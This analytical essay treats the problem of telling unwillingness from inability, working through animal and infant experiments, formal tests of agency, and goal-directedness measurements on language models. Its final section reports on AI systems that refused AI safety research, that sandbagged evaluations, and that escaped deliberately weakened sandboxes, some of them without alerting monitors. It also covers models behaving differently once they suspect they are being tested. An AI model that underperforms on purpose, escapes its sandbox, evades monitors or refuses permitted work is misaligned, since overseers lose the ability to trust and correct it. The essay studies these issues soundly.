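In *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, Call, Hare and colleagues (2004) tested chimpanzees by having a person feed them fruit through a hole in a clear panel. In some trials she brought the fruit close and teasingly pulled it back. In others she dropped it, or the hole was too small. When the hole was too small, the fruit could not have come through whatever she wanted, so her failure to deliver it did not alone show whether she was willing.

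Later researchers adapted the experiment for other species. Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *Unwilling or unable?*, offered dogs sausage through holes in a panel that the dogs could not get round. Schünemann, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*, let dogs walk round the partition to the food and measured how long the dogs waited first. The table gives the main results from four of these experiments, including one on Tonkean macaque monkeys.

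| Subjects | Teasing giver compared with clumsy giver | Teasing giver compared with blocked giver |
|---|---|---|
| 12 chimpanzees | left sooner; no clear difference in begging | begged more; no clear difference in leaving |
| 15 Tonkean macaques | not tested | grabbed at the food more; begged less |
| 51 dogs that could walk round | waited longer before walking round | waited longer before walking round |
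| 48 dogs that could not | spent more time away, and more time sitting or lying down | spent less time away, but more time sitting or lying down |

Six capuchin monkeys and 21 horses also reacted differently to teasing and clumsy givers, and three grey parrots to teasing and blocked ones.

Each comparison has a weakness. The teasing and clumsy givers move differently, so an animal could tell them apart by their hand movements alone. The teasing and blocked givers can move in much the same way, but the hole is then open for the teaser and closed for the blocked giver, and an animal could react to that. Treating the teaser differently from both of the others on a single measure would be stronger evidence. The chimpanzees didn't do this on either measure in the table. Compared with how they responded to the teaser, their begging differed only for the blocked giver, and their leaving differed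 only for the clumsy one.

The direction of the difference also varies. Chimpanzees begged more from a teaser than from a blocked giver, while macaques begged less. The macaque result comes from *Correction* (Canteloup and Meunier, 2019), a reanalysis the researchers published after learning of errors in their original statistics. Each species may have had a good reason to react as it did. But if a difference in either direction counts as understanding, an animal that merely notices a change will pass the test.

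Both groups of dogs treated the teaser differently from the other two givers. The dogs that could walk round spent on average 43% of their total waiting time with the teaser, 32% with the clumsy giver and 25% with the blocked one. Schünemann and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a dog should hesitate to take food that someone means to keep. However, the experimenter knew which condition she was in, and she said "ha-ha!" when teasing, "oops!" when dropping the food and "oh!" when blocked. The dogs may have heard "ha-ha!" as a command to stay put. In the blocked condition, the closed gap itself gave the dogs a reason to walk round, whatever they thought of the person behind it. Twelve dogs did so as soon as an assistant closed the gap, before anyone had failed to give them anything, and the experimenters had to start again with them.

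Völter and colleagues removed some of these cues. Their experimenter wore a mask, kept a neutral expression and said nothing. Each dog had four 30-second trials per condition, and eight cameras tracked its movements so that the results didn't depend only on people scoring the videos. Dogs stayed longest with the clumsy giver and left the blocked one soonest. This makes sense if dogs wait longer when food seems more likely, since even a willing person can't pass food through a closed hole. In that case, a short wait isn't evidence that the dog thinks the person is unwilling.

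The dogs also sat and lay down more with the teaser than in either of the other conditions, and nobody is sure why. They may have been trying to appease her, offering a trick that usually earns them a treat, or giving up. They may have sat less in the blocked condition simply because, with the holes closed, they spent time wandering round the room, visiting their owners and trying the wire mesh at the sides.

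Völter and colleagues also tested whether dogs expect an unwilling person to be unwilling in other situations. Another 48 dogs watched one woman tease and another fumble, then chose which to approach. They showed no preference, with 47% going first to the clumsy woman. They also didn't prefer a bowl that the clumsy woman pointed to. Both women had given the dogs plenty of sausage between the failures, which may have evened out the dogs' opinions of them. Still, most people treated this way would have formed a view about which woman was on their side.

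### Is it the person or the gate?

Hyowon Gweon and Laura Schulz (2011) tested whether 16-month-olds can tell if a failure is due to a toy or to the person using it. The infants watched adults press a button on a green toy that sometimes played a sound. For some infants, the adults failed equally often, which suggests a faulty toy. For others, one adult always succeeded and another always failed, which suggests that the second adult was using the toy wrong. The infants then tried the toy and got no sound. Those with reason to blame the toy tended to reach for a different one, while those with reason to blame the user tended to hand it to a parent.

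Bastos, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Do dogs rationally infer the causes of failed actions?*, adapted this for dogs, using two pet gates. In the first experiment, one person opened both gates and another failed to open either. In the second, with different dogs, both people opened the same gate and failed to open the other. Afterwards, a person stood at each gate while the owner called the dog from the far side. A dog that understood the failures should have gone to the competent person in the first experiment and to the working gate in the second.

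The dogs, 20 in each experiment, chose at random. In the main analysis, the results were about three and a half times as probable if dogs choose by chance as under the alternative hypothesis in the first experiment, and about five times as probable in the second. This is only moderate evidence, and each dog had just two trials. Bastos and colleagues also note that the dogs may have struggled to follow two people and two gates at once, or that hearing their owner call may have distracted them from everything else.

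Even so, the gates test the counterfactual condition more directly than the feeding hole does. You can learn about a person from her failure to open a gate only if you know whether it would open for someone else. A dog that has learned what usually happens after a person jerks her hand back can do well at the feeding hole without considering whether she could have acted otherwise.

### Copying an odd action

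György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király (2002) tested whether infants' copying depends on whether the person they watched could have acted otherwise. Infants of 14 months watched a woman switch on a light-box by leaning forward and touching it with her forehead. For some infants, her hands were free and resting on the table. For others, she said she was cold and used both hands to hold a blanket round her shoulders. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her with her hands free used their own heads to touch the box, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket.

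In the proposed explanation, which Gergely and colleagues called rational imitation, infants apply the counterfactual condition before they can talk. If the woman could have used her hands but used her head instead, she presumably had a reason, so using the head may be worth trying. If she used her head because her hands were holding a blanket, an infant with free hands may as well use them.

Markus Paulus and colleagues (2011) proposed a simpler explanation. An infant who leans forward to touch a box with its forehead has to prop itself up on its hands. The woman with free hands had hers on the table, so the infants could copy her movement. The woman in the blanket leaned forward without propping herself up on her hands, which the infants couldn't do. They tested 95 infants in five conditions that varied both how well the model's posture matched the infants' abilities and how sensible her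 action looked, and concluded that the match mattered more.

Miriam Beisert and colleagues (2012) suspected that the blanket distracted infants from what the head was doing. When they changed how eye-catching the surroundings were in the two original conditions, the results were the opposite of what rational imitation predicts.

A similar dispute arose over dogs. *Popperian Dogs* (Huber, 2026), a review of reasoning in dogs, describes an experiment in which dogs watched another dog pull a rod with its paw, although dogs prefer to use their mouths. The observers copied the paw action when the demonstrator's mouth was empty, but used their mouths when the demonstrator had a ball in its mouth. But Schünemann and colleagues cite later work suggesting that the observers were looking at the ball and missed the paw.

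The blanket and the ball both remove the demonstrator's alternative and give the observer something else to look at. An experimenter could separate these effects by adding an equally distracting object that leaves the demonstrator free, such as a blanket draped over her shoulders that she doesn't need to hold. If infants still copied her use of her head, distraction would be a poor explanation of why they hadn't copied it before. The experimenter would also have to keep the demonstrator's hands in the same place to address Paulus's objection.

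Even if the original interpretation survives these objections, Huber notes that observers might need only the visible facts (the action, the result and what was in the way) and no idea of what the demonstrator was thinking. I can see that a man carrying two suitcases had to push the door with his shoulder, and so learn nothing from his using it, without forming any opinion about his mind. An infant could therefore be sensitive to whether someone had an alternative without thinking of that person as rational.

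### When there is only one thing to take

The need for an alternative is most obvious when you infer preferences. If the last biscuit on the plate is ginger and a guest takes it, you can't tell whether she prefers ginger to chocolate.

Experiments on infants' understanding of preference start from a design by Amanda Woodward (1998). Infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two objects until the infants lost interest. An experimenter then swapped the objects' positions. Infants looked longer when the hand took its old path to the other object than when it took a new path to the original object, as though they had expected it to keep reaching for the same object.

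Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon (2005) showed five-month-olds a version in which a self-propelled box moved towards the objects. When the box had repeatedly gone to one of two objects, infants looked longer if it later went to the other. When only one object had been present at first, they looked for about the same time whichever object the box later went to. This would be expected if infants ascribe a preference only when there was a choice.

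The second result has another possible explanation. Infants who had seen only one object saw the other for the first time in the test. They may have stared at it because it was new, wherever the box went, which would hide any difference between the two events.

Madison Pesowski, Stephanie Denison and Ori Friedman (2016) told children and adults stories in which a character took the worse of two toys, then asked about the character's preference. Three- and four-year-olds were more likely to say that the character preferred the worse toy if the character had taken it than if the character had taken neither, so a single action influenced their answers. From the age of five, children were less likely to infer this preference if something had physically prevented the character from taking the better toy.

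It would be strange if infants took account of missing alternatives at five months and then did not do so again until they were about five years old. The tasks do differ, since the younger children had to answer a question about what a character likes, and to answer well they had to set aside what the character had just done. But the gap is a reason to be careful about describing the infants' looking times as judgements about preference.

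Pesowski and colleagues also found that neither children nor adults seem to have a single, general idea of constraint. Five- and six-year-olds took account of physical obstacles and of social or moral constraints, but had trouble seeing why it matters whether the character knows about the better toy. Adults took account of obstacles and ignorance, but social or moral constraints made no difference to their answers. Ignorance should matter as much as a physical obstacle, because a character who doesn't know about the better toy will take the worse one whichever she would prefer. Social rules are a harder case because the character could break them, so taking the worse toy may show respect for the rule rather than a preference for the toy.

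### Essays written to order

Adults understand what it means to have no choice, but they don't always fully account for it. Edward Jones and Victor Harris (1967) asked American students to read a short essay for or against Fidel Castro and estimate the writer's real attitude, on a scale from 10 (against) to 70 (for). When students believed the writer had chosen the side, their estimates averaged about 60 for the pro-Castro essay and 17 for the anti-Castro essay. When they believed somebody had assigned the side, the estimates were about 44 and 23.

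The readers did make some allowance for the assignment, since it halved the gap from 42 points to 21. But if everybody obeys, a student told to praise Castro will praise him whatever she thinks, so the side she took should not affect the readers' estimate of her opinion.

This result became the standard example of what psychologists call the correspondence bias, the tendency to explain behaviour by a person's character even when the situation accounts for it. One defence of the readers is that someone who hates Castro may argue for him weakly, or find no good arguments, so a convincing essay could be some evidence of sympathy. Another is that the readers may not have fully believed that the writers had been assigned their positions.

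Even a little doubt about whether writers followed the assignment can justify inferring different attitudes from favourable and unfavourable essays. To take invented figures, suppose that 20% of students support Castro, and that readers suspect one writer in three of having ignored the assignment and written what they believed. The rest write the side they were assigned, half for Castro and half against. A supporter then writes a favourable essay with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, and an opponent with probability 1/3. A favourable essay therefore doubles the odds that its author supports Castro, which raises the probability from 20% to 33%. An unfavourable essay halves the odds, which lowers the probability to 11%.

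I doubt this excuses all of the readers, because they would need to be quite suspicious of a simple instruction that students normally follow. But the example makes it harder to say how large their mistake was, because that depends on how binding they thought the assignment was and how binding it would really have been.

Adults also judge much simpler actions by imperfect signs. In *(Un)intentionality bias in action observation revisited*, Tidoni, Merritt and Adeyemi (2025) showed people a finger attached to a pulling device as it pushed a button, and asked whether the person had moved the finger intentionally. The viewers said they relied on signs such as when the movement began, how fast it seemed and how the hand was held. They rated the action as more intentional when the finger was bent than when it was straight. A bent finger looks more like it is about to press something, but a machine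 can also pull a bent finger.

Tidoni and colleagues found that viewers' judgements changed with posture and with differences between the viewers. They therefore reject, for their own results, some psychologists' view that people see human movements as intentional by default and have to correct themselves. They propose instead that people combine several sources of information, whether they ascribe an intention or deny one. If so, a mistake about the finger may come from relying on a misleading cue rather than from a general tendency to see intentions.

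### Why a shared judgement may still be wrong

In most of these experiments, researchers count a response as correct if it fits how the situation was meant to look. The seemingly clumsy experimenter was following instructions to drop the sausage repeatedly on purpose, and she could have handed it over at any time. Völter's experimenter even slid the cover over the holes herself before offering food through them. A dog that walked away from the seemingly clumsy experimenter because it was convinced she was withholding the sausage deliberately would have been right, but the researchers would have counted it as failing to distinguish her from the teaser.

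The experiments can still show how animals and infants respond to the appearance of trying. But to find out how often observers are right, a researcher would need cases with independent evidence of what the person could have done. She might film people with and without a hand injury leaving a jar unopened, ask viewers which ones were unable to open it, and compare their answers with the medical records. Even then, viewers who judged people accurately might misjudge other animals, such as an octopus.

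The counterfactual condition rests on the probabilities set out earlier, so it doesn't depend on how many people follow it. The students who read an attitude into an assigned essay ignored it, and nine-month-olds who grow impatient with a teaser may be applying it, but neither result shows whether the condition is correct. If infants do apply it, this may help explain why Fichte found it so natural to say that another being "could also have overstepped" its sphere, though he would still have to find out whether the being in front of him could have done so.

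## Formal tests of agency in artificial systems

People readily see aims in moving things, and even simple shapes on a screen can seem to chase or avoid one another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats AI systems as an especially striking case of this effect. Because people form these impressions so easily, computer scientists have looked for definitions of agency that they can check by calculation or experiment.

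Many formal tests of agency begin with Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The physical stance instead predicts a thing's behavior from its makeup and the laws of physics. Dennett thinks we may ascribe beliefs and desires to a system to the extent that this helps us predict it. Newton's laws directly give the parabola of a falling stone, whereas if you say the stone wants to reach the ground, you still have to explain why it wants to get there along that curve. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it wants the room at 20 degrees" is about as simple as "it turns on the heating below 20 degrees".

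The intentional stance doesn't require that an agent could have acted otherwise. If you suppose that the stranger at the locked gate is polite, you will correctly predict that she stops, even though the lock would have stopped her anyway. The formal definitions restore this requirement in different ways.

### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use Bayesian inference to judge whether a system is better described as a device or an agent. They describe a device by a rule for reacting to its inputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. They start with even odds and update them according to how probable each description makes the observed behaviour.

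"Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency" compares two explanations of how a triangle moves through a small maze containing four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, it reacts only to its last move and to whatever is in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. If it is an agent, it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of error. The odds were more than 200 million to one in favour of a device when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and about 900 to one in favour of an agent when it went straight to the magenta balloon. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by reacting alone.

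If the triangle had only one possible move at each step, both descriptions would predict its path with certainty and the odds would stay even, as they do at the locked gate. But the calculation uses only what the system actually did, and Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that it may therefore count a lucky fit as agency. Their example is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, and so does about as well as anything could at the goal of stopping the water.

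### Would it change its policy?

Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Luther meets this version of the counterfactual condition, since he would have acted differently if his reasons had been different.

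In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. An experimenter can reverse these probabilities by putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, or by making the floor so icy that the mouse slips 75% of the time. In the second case, the mouse should choose left because it will usually slip to the right. A mouse that wants cheese and has had time to learn about either change will switch to choosing left.

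A barometer also changes when the world changes, so that alone isn't enough to show agency. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a second experiment, in which the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up. If the mouse was adapting to get the cheese, it should now stop responding to where the cheese is, whereas the barometer's needle would keep following the air pressure even if nobody read it. A similar experiment separates ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, which would show that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

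Kenton and colleagues prove that such experiments correctly identify the agents in a system and their goals, but the proof assumes that agents always respond optimally. A real mouse might be slow to learn about the ice, and an experimenter could then wrongly conclude that it wasn't an agent.

### Scoring the evidence

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. It measures how much better you can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by supposing that it acts at random:

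MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. U is a utility function that represents the goal, π is the system's actual policy, D is each decision the system makes, and n_D is the number of actions available at D. Each policy π′ models how something pursuing U with a given level of competence would behave if it were otherwise as random as possible. The score uses the π′ that best predicts the system's decisions.

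Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model predicts exactly that, so the first term averages 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess between two directions gives log ½ = −0.69. The mouse scores the difference, 0.19. If it always went towards the cheese, it would score 0.69. (It would also score 0.69 if it always ran away, because the measure, like the record of the reversed neighbour, doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from pursuing its opposite.)

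MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score cannot exceed the sum of log n_D over all decisions, where n_D is the number of actions available at decision D. If only one action is available each time, every term is log 1 = 0. A mouse in a narrow tube that carries it to the cheese therefore scores zero, however much it wants the cheese. They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. A goal that is easy to reach by accident also yields less evidence. In a simulated world, the best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 18.9 when it covered four.

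Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, worry that such measures confuse having a goal with being able to pursue it. They imagine a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, so that its best possible behaviour is the same as random behaviour. This is not a serious problem for the score that MacDermott and colleagues propose, because they say that it measures evidence, and that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. The paralysed stranger, who is perfectly rational, would also score zero.

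### The robot and the charger

Suppose a robot starts each evening in the middle of a corridor with a charger at the east end. During training, its program received a reward whenever the robot reached the charger, and it learned to drive east. One evening, someone moves the charger to the west end. Would the robot drive west?

If engineers train a robot to drive east to its charger, then move the charger west and leave the program frozen, the robot still drives east and runs out of power where the charger used to be. If they train it again with the charger in its new place, it learns to drive west and reaches the charger every time. So the frozen program would not have acted otherwise if the charger had been elsewhere, but the program together with the training that produces it would have.

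Kenton and colleagues reach the same result for a thermostat. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on whenever the room got cold, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the replacement. The researchers conclude that a trained program is generally not an agent by their definition, although the training process is. They add that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

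The robot's score also depends on whether the charger's position varies. When the charger is always at the east end, driving east is the best policy and the robot scores the maximum of 0.69, but the same program scores 0 if the charger is equally often at either end. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this weakness and suggest that interventions like Kenton's might distinguish true goals from goals that merely fit the behaviour so far.

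A better robot might use a camera to steer towards the charger wherever it sees it. To test this robot, you would have to change what its actions do, for example by reversing the steering so that a command to go left sends it right. A third robot might also check whether it is getting closer and reverse its commands if it isn't.

| Frozen program | Charger moved | Steering reversed |
|---|---|---|
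| Always drives east | misses it | misses it |
| Steers towards the charger it sees | reaches it | misses it |
| Also checks whether it is getting closer | reaches it | reaches it |

With suitable retraining, all three robots would reach the charger in both cases, so retraining hides the differences between them. Testing whether a robot itself responds to the charger's location therefore requires keeping its program fixed. The fact that the first robot would learn to drive west is evidence about its training rather than about the robot itself, though it can still help predict what the same training will produce later.

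A language model in ordinary use is like the frozen robots, because its numerical weights don't change while people talk to it. Kenton and colleagues point out that it is easy to tell humans in words that their actions will have new consequences. You can tell a language model the same way, and if it then acts accordingly, it has still adapted without any retraining.

### Measurements on language models

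A language model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two, which makes their study a machine counterpart of the experiments on unwilling and unable people. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

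Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 centimetres on average, full use of its measuring skill would give 18, and it actually reaches 17 (the figures are invented). Its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or 2/3. A clumsy model that does its best scores 1. If only one tower were possible, all three heights would be the same and the score would be 0/0, which is undefined.

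Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing each ability separately. In one test, the model had to state a block's height and could measure it any number of times, with a random error each time. All eight models, from early 2025 or before, took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. When building a tower, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built a poor tower without taking any. A prompt telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but did not close it.

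The separate test shows that a model has the general ability to measure carefully. It is less certain that the model could have used that ability during the larger task, although Everitt and colleagues found that the longer text didn't explain the drop in performance. Developers also often train models to keep their answers short, so a model that seems to be slacking on the tower may instead be aiming for brevity.

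Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, came closer to moving the charger. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, a text map of a maze and let it move towards a goal one step at a time. Then they rotated or mirrored the maze, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to how well the model did. Without retraining, it went to wherever the goal now was, like the robot with the camera.

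They also varied whether picking up a key was useful. When a locked door blocked the way, the model needed the key and fetched it every time. The key was useless in mazes without a door, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. The drop from 100% to 17% is good evidence that the model mostly fetched the key to open the door. The remaining 17% suggests that it also has some tendency to pick up keys regardless of their use, perhaps because keys in stories and games are usually worth having.

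Behaviour alone can't show whether a model's wrong turn in a maze came from a weak goal or a mistaken belief about the maze. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained small programs to read the model's internal activity. The programs recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. An observer with such a map can ask whether a move made sense given the model's own estimate of where the goal was.

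Other measurements don't test a counterfactual. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) had several models play the board game Risk and counted how often their written plans mentioned the final objective. Gemini's plans did so 58.5% of the time, Claude's 3.1% and GPT-5.1's 0.4%. Overall, the models gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns with such plans and 4.1 on other turns. But nearly all those plans were Gemini's, so the comparison may show only that Gemini played better. A player can also pursue an objective without mentioning it. A more informative test would be to change the winning conditions halfway through the game and see whose moves changed.

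### Does agency depend on the description?

The charger example gave two answers because it left open whether "the robot" included its training. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every test of agency relies on choices of this kind. An observer has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to use in judging whether it causes its own actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. If any goal counted, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be said to have that as its goal. When the third robot reverses its commands, an observer can describe it as changing its policy or as carrying out a longer policy that it had all along.

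Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on the choice of variables. MacDermott and colleagues found an awkward case in which Kenton's method identifies an agent in one diagram of the mouse but not in another with essentially the same causes, because only the first diagram labels certain variables as "mechanisms".

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that Abel's view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes sorting systems into three classes by how they process information, with agency possible only in the highest. This approach also needs a boundary, however, because it has to distinguish information outside the system from states inside it.

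The observer chooses which question to ask but not its answer, so the objection also relies on a false assumption, that whatever depends on a frame is up to the observer. If the charger were moved, the frozen robot would miss it and a retrained one would reach it, and anyone can test both claims by moving the charger. Some questions also suit a given purpose better than others. To infer from an action that something acted for a reason, you have to draw the boundary around whatever is supposed to have the reason.

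Rajcic and Søgaard's doubts about goals are harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, and to eat it now or keep it for later. An experimenter can swap the cheese or delay the meal, but some finer distinction will always remain untested. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their examples support a weaker conclusion, that an observer can establish that the mouse's route depends on the cheese without knowing exactly how to describe what it wants.

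### From goals to reasons

Some results suggest that these tests can reveal more than an agent's goal. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) considers a doctor who changes her treatments when the diseases in a population change. Someone who sees only how her treatments change can work out what she believes causes what. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that does well enough at a wide range of simple goals must have learned a model of its surroundings, and that an observer can extract this model from its policy. Fichte held that nothing can form a concept of an end without some knowledge of the object it will act on, and these results offer a way to look for such knowledge.

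But knowing what an action will lead to is different from understanding why it would be good to do. Suppose you tell the third robot that the charger is faulty and may start a fire. If it carries on, it has ignored a good reason to stop. If it stays away, it may have understood the danger, or its designers may have included a penalty for faulty chargers. A utility function can account for fires as well as battery charge, so a high score for goal-directedness is consistent with both explanations.

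A very stable goal may be evidence that a system does not respond to reasons. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that gives a system the lowest mark for purpose if its behaviour is purely reactive, and takes into account whether its goal survives attempts to redirect it. Counting resistance in the system's favour is sensible if the attempts are tricks, but an agent that responds to reasons should give up a goal when it hears a good enough argument against it. A tester would therefore need to try good arguments as well as tricks.

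In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that language models are guided by reasons. A model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and a random draw usually selects one. Keshet argues that such variation isn't choice. MacDermott's measure is consistent with this view, since it gives a score of zero to a system that acts purely at random. If a model could have produced a different word only because the draw might have gone differently, it doesn't meet the counterfactual condition in the sense required for inferring rationality.

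Keshet also argues that a mapping from inputs to probable outputs fully describes how these models work. That wouldn't show that the models lack reasons, any more than a complete physical description of a person's brain would show that she lacks them. Keshet further claims that a model's outputs have only a borrowed meaning and that the model isn't committed to them. A goal-directedness score can't settle this, because the score would be the same whether or not the claim was true.

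These tests also do not detect consciousness. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton's definition and describes the resulting agency as functional rather than phenomenal, meaning it concerns what a system does and not whether it experiences anything. A robot that reaches its charger in every test may feel nothing when its battery runs low, and a paralysed person would score zero even when in great pain.

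## What an AI system's restraint shows about it

Suppose an office assistant built on a language model is looking for a missing invoice. It has searched the folders its manager named and found nothing. The next folder holds staff salary records, and the assistant does not open it.

An AI assistant that leaves a folder marked "salaries" unopened may lack the password or the skill to open it. Its training may make it refuse to open anything with that label, whatever the reasons for doing so. It may be staying out because the salaries are private. Or it may be staying out because it is being watched, and would look inside if it thought nobody would find out. An assistant that fears discovery is also acting for a reason, but it shouldn't be left unsupervised.

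These explanations predict different things when the circumstances change:

| Why it leaves the folder closed | Faced with an ordinary folder | With permission from the payroll manager | Without permission, if it believes nobody will check |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't open folders | stays out | stays out | stays out |
| Training fixed a refusal | opens it | stays out | stays out |
| It grasps that the salaries are private | opens it | opens it | stays out |
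| It thinks someone is watching | opens it | opens it | opens it |

In real systems, a refusal can have two causes at once, and a seeming inability can be a choice. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes did badly in tests to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Researchers call this sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found that models could sandbag when prompted to, but as of December 2025 had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. So a failed test is some evidence of inability, but success on other tasks that need the same skill would count against inability.

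It is hard to prove that a refusal is fixed, but there can be reason to suspect it. AISI often saw models refuse to help with research on AI safety in earlier rounds of testing. Such refusals almost disappeared with two of Anthropic's 2026 models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. The reasons for helping with safety research are unlikely to have changed that much between models, so the earlier refusals probably had more to do with training than with the merits of the requests.

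### A sandbox with a way out

Anthropic has tested its models' restraint by putting them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping, so the models had both a reason to escape and the opportunity. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, in 3.1%.

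Inability probably doesn't explain the newest model's restraint. An older model found a way out in nearly 40% of the scenarios, and Anthropic considers Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. AISI also asked a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, to break out of simulated sandboxes. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model refused in 64% of runs. But in the least protected sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without alerting the monitor, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

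The two tests are too different to compare their rates directly. Still, it would make sense for a model to leave a sandbox more often when the people running the test ask it to, since their request is a kind of permission. The model refused anyway in 64% of runs, and the reason is unclear. It may have doubted that the request was legitimate or followed a rule against escaping that no permission could override.

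A single act of restraint is weak evidence about an AI system. Mythos 5 stayed inside in 61% of Anthropic's scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in about 97%, so seeing one of the two stay inside once raises the odds that it is the newer model by a factor of only 1.6. Over 1,800 scenarios, the difference is unmistakable. It must come from how Anthropic made the newer model, but we can't tell from the rates whether the model learned a fixed rule, a better understanding of why it should stay inside, or a habit of behaving well when it might be watched.

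### When the model suspects a test

Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. 凤凰网 reports that in one of AISI's pre-release tests, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs.

Suppose one program stays inside its sandbox 97% of the time, whether or not it suspects a test. Another stays inside 99% of the time when it suspects a test, but only 50% of the time when it doesn't. If both suspect a test in 96% of scenarios, the second program also stays inside about 97% of the time overall (0.96 × 99% + 0.04 × 50%). The two get the same score, but in a setting where neither suspected a test, the first would leave its sandbox in 3% of cases and the second in 50%.

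The watchful program is like the gate with a sensor, which shuts when someone is on the lawn and so produces the same record as a considerate neighbour. Looking only at the scenarios in which it does not suspect a test would expose it. There would be about 72 of these out of 1,800, and the conscientious program would overstep in two of them, the watchful one in 36. But this requires knowing when a model does not suspect a test, and a model may suspect one without saying so. According to Anthropic's documentation, Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness of being evaluated into words.

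AISI's 96% doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is watchful in this sense. A shopper may notice the security camera without intending to steal anything. A model can also consider whether something is a test without concluding that it is, or reach that conclusion without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to go further by reading the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic does little to estimate whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

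A model that thinks a situation is only a test could either hold back or overstep. It may overstep because it believes nobody can get hurt. OpenAI describes another failure, in which a model correctly recognises that it is being tested but wrongly concludes that the test rewards following dangerous instructions, when the test checks whether it will refuse them.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, cast models as research assistants in an AI laboratory, in a setting the models could not reliably tell from real use. Another is to suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, describes how Anthropic looks inside a model for unspoken awareness of a test, suppresses it, and studies how the model then behaves. This comes close to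 changing only one belief, though the suppression may have other effects.

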